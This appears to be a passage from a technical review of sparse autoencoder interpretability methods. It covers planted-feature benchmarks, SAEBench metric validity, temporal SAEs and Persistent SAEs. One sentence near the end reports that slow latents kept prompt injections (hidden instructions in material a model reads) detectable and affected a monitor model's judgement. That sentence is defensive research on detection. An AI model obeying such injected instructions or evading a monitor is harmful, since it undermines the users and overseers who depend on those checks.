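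Curvature is a particular problem for paired inputs. On the circle, moving one hour later shifts the activation in opposite directions from midnight and from noon, and the shift from 6 a.m. is perpendicular to both. A sparse-shift autoencoder could find two directions that span the circle's plane, but no single direction for "an hour later". All the theorems about it assume that each change in a concept moves the activation along a fixed line.

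A planted circle would be easy to add to a generator, but the scoring would have to change because decoder cosine and the usual MCC both require a single true direction, which a circle doesn't have. An experimenter could instead check whether the latents span the right plane and whether their joint values recover the angle. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso name curved features as a possible extension of their benchmark but expect evaluation to be difficult.

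### Which measures follow planted-feature quality

On a language model, researchers have to judge guidance by indirect measures. Chanin audited those in SAEBench, the standard evaluation suite for language-model SAEs. Besides the description test mentioned at the start, he examined four kinds:

- Sparse probing trains a classifier for a known concept using only a few latents.
- RAVEL edits latents to change one attribute of something, such as a city's country, and checks whether its other attributes stay the same.
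- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents linked to one class and compares the damage to that class's classifier with the damage to others.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that relies on a misleading attribute, removes the latents linked to that attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears.

Chanin built versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR for SynthSAEBench and applied them to the 35 SAEs described earlier. He then compared the rankings with those given by the MCC on decoder directions. RAVEL and the description test need real text, so he couldn't check them this way.

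He also made two damaged versions of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder, so each latent had another latent's direction. The other had random weights and the same number of active latents as the original.

| Measure | Rank correlation with planted MCC | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.49 to 0.87 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
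| Description test | Not testable | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | Not testable | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| TPP, 10 latents | −0.03 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.65 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

The sparse-probing correlations use 16 latents and cover features within the dictionary's expected range, alone or in combination. The language-model scores use five latents. The RAVEL column shows the RAVEL score for keeping attributes separate.

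Sparse probing tracked planted quality best, but it uses only the latents' values, so shuffling the decoder did not affect it. It can still correlate with the MCC on decoder directions because ordinary training tends to improve the encoder and decoder together.

Guidance can break that connection. In the French and Paris example, an accurate label made the latent fire on exactly the right examples, so a sparse probe for "French" would score perfectly even though the latent's decoder direction tilted by 27 degrees. Chanin's correlations come from unguided SAEs, so they don't show that sparse probing can rank guided ones. Someone could test this by adding SAEs guided by accurate and biased labels to his set and recalculating the correlation.

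TPP and SCR do depend on the decoder, but they have other faults. A dictionary made from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. SCR's correlation with the MCC was 0.65 when Chanin removed 10 latents, but −0.64 when he removed 500. When he removed 50 or more latents, TPP fell during training on Gemma-2-2B, which would suggest that training made the SAEs worse. He recommends using neither metric.

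That leaves RAVEL as the only measure in the table that responds to the decoder and that Chanin still recommends, specifically its separation score. But it has never been checked against planted features. A tilted decoder is the main concern for a guided dictionary, and the suite has no measure that is both sensitive to it and validated on known directions.

The correlations may also depend on the generator. On variants of SynthSAEBench, SCR's correlation among trained SAEs ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Chanin thinks this swing is too large to be explained by noise in the choice of tasks. But each variant had only five trained SAEs, and the correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5. The swing is therefore more a reason for caution about SCR than a measurement of how much the generator matters.

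### Small differences and high floors

Guided methods often differ from their controls by small amounts, so a researcher who trains one guided and one unguided SAE could easily mistake luck for a benefit of guidance. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B, each from three random starts. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the versions, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different version did best in each set of random starts.

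Sparse probing accuracy is also high for a dictionary that has learned nothing. The SAE with random weights had 74% accuracy, so an accuracy of 86% is an improvement of about 11 percentage points. Reporting that improvement would be more informative than reporting the raw score.

The random baselines in Korznikov and colleagues' study came much closer to trained SAEs on the description test, sparse probing and causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues still trained part of each dictionary, whereas Chanin randomised the whole SAE and adjusted only the firing threshold, which may explain why Chanin's random weights scored lower. The results suggest that a dictionary needs some training to score well on these measures but does not need to learn the right decoder directions. The shuffled-decoder results support the same conclusion for probing and descriptions.

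A researcher could build a similar baseline for guidance by freezing the decoder at random directions and training the encoder with the guiding term. If the usual advantage on a probe remained, it could not be due to better decoder directions.

### Pairs chosen by the researcher

On language-model activations, the sparse-shift autoencoder reached an MCC of 0.90 for word pairs with correlated language changes. This shows that its latents can separate changes the researchers had labelled. Correlated changes are harder to separate than independent ones, and the result supports the claim that sparse differences contain useful information.

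A latent can match its label perfectly even if its decoder direction also contains a second change that always accompanies the labelled one, as in the earlier example of gender and formality. For a language latent, new pairs that change formality within one language would reveal this problem, because a correct latent should stay near zero on them.

### Temporal SAEs on questions and preference data

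Bhalla and colleagues tested Temporal SAEs on Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B. They trained classifiers on the latents from the last 20 tokens of exam questions to predict the question's subject, which question the token came from, and the token's part of speech. They treat these as measures of meaning, context and syntax. Temporal SAEs did considerably better than unguided SAEs on meaning and context, with little or no loss on syntax. Reconstruction was nearly the same. On Gemma-2-2B, Temporal SAEs explained 75% of the variance, compared with 75–76% for the unguided SAEs.

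The context result partly follows from how temporal SAEs are trained. They learn to give neighbouring tokens similar codes and tokens from other sequences different ones, so their codes should help identify a token's source. The subject result appears to depend less on the training objective, since the training signal contains no subjects. However, all tokens in a question share its subject, so a classifier trained and tested on tokens from the same questions could predict the subject just by recognising the question. Holding out whole questions for testing would prevent this.

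Changes to the training procedure separate the two kinds of information. The table gives the change in each probing score on Pythia-160m, relative to the standard Temporal SAE.

| Change | Meaning | Context | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random earlier token | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Put half the latents in the high-level block | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Penalise change between neighbours, without mismatched pairs | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

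Comparing tokens further apart made the latents much better at identifying the question but slightly worse at identifying its subject. The signal therefore seems to select for whatever stays the same within a text, as the earlier calculation with topics and formatting states predicted. If it mainly selected for meaning, both should have improved. None of these changes removes the information in the signal, but pairing each token with one from another document would, while keeping the contrastive loss.

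The latents' persistence comes at least partly from the model, not just from the training loss. A Temporal SAE's encoder processes each activation separately, so if a latent stays active for 50 tokens, something in each of those 50 activations must make it fire. The loss can influence which directions the latents follow and how those directions are mixed, but it cannot create a lasting signal that the model lacks. When Bhalla and colleagues joined an unrelated passage to the end of a text, some latents continued to fire, which suggests that the model still carried traces of the earlier passage.

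Two other results rely less on the probes. In tests with 30 features, changing high-level latents produced text that better combined relevance and coherence than changing latents from other SAEs, which often made the model repeat words. This shows that the decoder directions affect the output. But like the AlignSAE swaps, it doesn't show that the directions are free of correlated concepts, since a direction that mixes a topic with its usual style could also work very well.

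The other result came from a dataset of human preferences between pairs of answers. Latents for formal language and transition phrases were more active in the rejected answers, for no obvious reason. Bhalla and colleagues then found that rejected answers averaged 49 tokens, compared with 38 for chosen ones. They had used the dictionary to find a difference in length that they could confirm without it. This is good evidence that the dictionary was useful for exploring the data, but it doesn't show whether the individual directions were accurate.

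### Smoothness from averaging the past

Lubana and colleagues use token order more directly in a method called Temporal Feature Analysis. It splits each activation into a predictable part, which an attention layer builds from earlier tokens, and a novel part, which an SAE encodes. The predictable part has no sparsity limit. On Gemma-2-2B, the combined reconstruction was about as good as that of the best ordinary SAE.

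The predictable code changed smoothly through stories, and its clusters seemed to follow events. In 50 stories that a language model wrote with clear event boundaries, tokens from the same event had much more similar predictable codes than tokens from different events. This difference was small for the novel code and for ordinary SAEs.

Averaging can produce this pattern even when the codes contain no information about the story. Suppose each token has an independent random code, and a smoothed code is the average of the last 50 codes. Two smoothed codes τ tokens apart have 50 − τ of these codes in common, so their expected similarity is 1 − τ/50, or zero beyond 50 tokens. If every event lasts 60 tokens, the average similarity is 0.60 within an event and 0.12 between neighbouring events, because tokens from the same event are usually closer together.

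A fair comparison would use pairs of tokens the same distance apart, some within an event and some across a boundary. Pure averaging would give both groups the same similarity. Lubana and colleagues have evidence against pure averaging, because their attention layer's weights form blocks within a text instead of a band of fixed width. The matched comparison would show how much those blocks add.

The same concern applies to a test in which the model read random walks on an invented graph, with a word for each node. The predictable code reproduced the shape of the graph more clearly than the other codes. But a walk visits neighbouring nodes one after another, so averaging recent tokens also brings neighbours together. Lubana and colleagues got stronger evidence by replacing the last token's representation with that of another node. For four of the nine nodes, the model's next-word predictions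 then changed as the graph required. The other codes did not allow such edits.

### Learning a timescale for each feature

Temporal SAEs and Temporal Feature Analysis both fix in advance which part of the code should carry lasting information. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) argue that this introduces experimenter bias, and they instead learn a separate timescale for each feature. The results above support their concern about bias to some extent, since changing the size of Bhalla and colleagues' high-level block changed the probe results.

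They began by asking whether the latents of ordinary SAEs already persist. For each latent, they measured how strongly activations point along its decoder direction, both when it fires and several tokens later. Suppose the average projection is 1, it rises to 5 when the latent fires, and it is still 3 ten tokens later. The remaining persistence is

(3 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

Shuffled documents, made by joining sentences from different documents, served as a control. They preserved the links within each sentence but broke the longer context. Persistence declined more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones, for both language models and both types of SAE. Past latent values from the true preceding text also helped reconstruct later activations, but those from shuffled documents did not.

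This control resembles the deliberately wrong signal that a fair test of guidance needs. It shows that the longer context matters and that the improvement doesn't come only from fitting extra weights. It also weakens the claim that ordinary SAEs cannot represent time, because their latents showed persistence without any temporal training.

The Persistent SAE then gives each latent j a state h that carries over from one token to the next:

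h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t − 1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t)

Here a is the ordinary sparse activation and λ is a learned number between 0 and 0.999. The decoder reconstructs the model's activation from h. With λ = 0, the latent has no memory. With λ = 0.98, a state loses half its value in about 34 tokens if nothing new arrives.

Most latents learned short timescales, and a small group learned long ones. Latents with higher λ also had longer-lasting projections in the model's activations. This is better evidence of recovery than smoothness in h, because the equation makes h smooth for any latent with a high λ. The slowest latents, chosen without labels, predicted the subject of a text nearly as well as latents chosen using subject labels. In a study of prompt injections (hidden instructions in material that a model reads), slow latents kept the injection detectable over long contexts and affected the judgement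 of a model acting as a monitor.

However, the learned timescale may differ from the feature's own. Suppose a planted topic has strength 1 for 50 tokens, and the encoder detects it perfectly at every token. With λ = 0, the reconstruction is exact. With λ = 0.98, the state starts at 0.02, reaches only 0.64 by the end of the topic and is still 0.32 after another 34 tokens. Without noise or a tight sparsity limit, reconstruction is best with no memory, even though the topic lasts 50 tokens.

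Memory helps when individual readings are noisy or when only a limited number of latents can fire at once. The sparsity limit applies to a but not to h, so a latent with memory can contribute to many tokens after firing on one. A higher λ may therefore reflect the limit as well as the persistence of the concept. An experimenter could easily check this with planted features by fixing how long each feature lasts, varying the limit and the noise, and seeing whether the learned timescales stay the same.

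Luo and colleagues also require every latent to fade exponentially, at one rate in all contexts, and they train on sequences of 256 tokens. They report similar distributions of timescales with other sequence lengths and random starts, which makes the choice of length and start less worrying. Learning the timescale removes the need to assign each latent to a slow or fast group in advance, but it doesn't make slowness a measure of meaning, because a feature that marks the moment a story contradicts itself would still be fast, however abstract it is.
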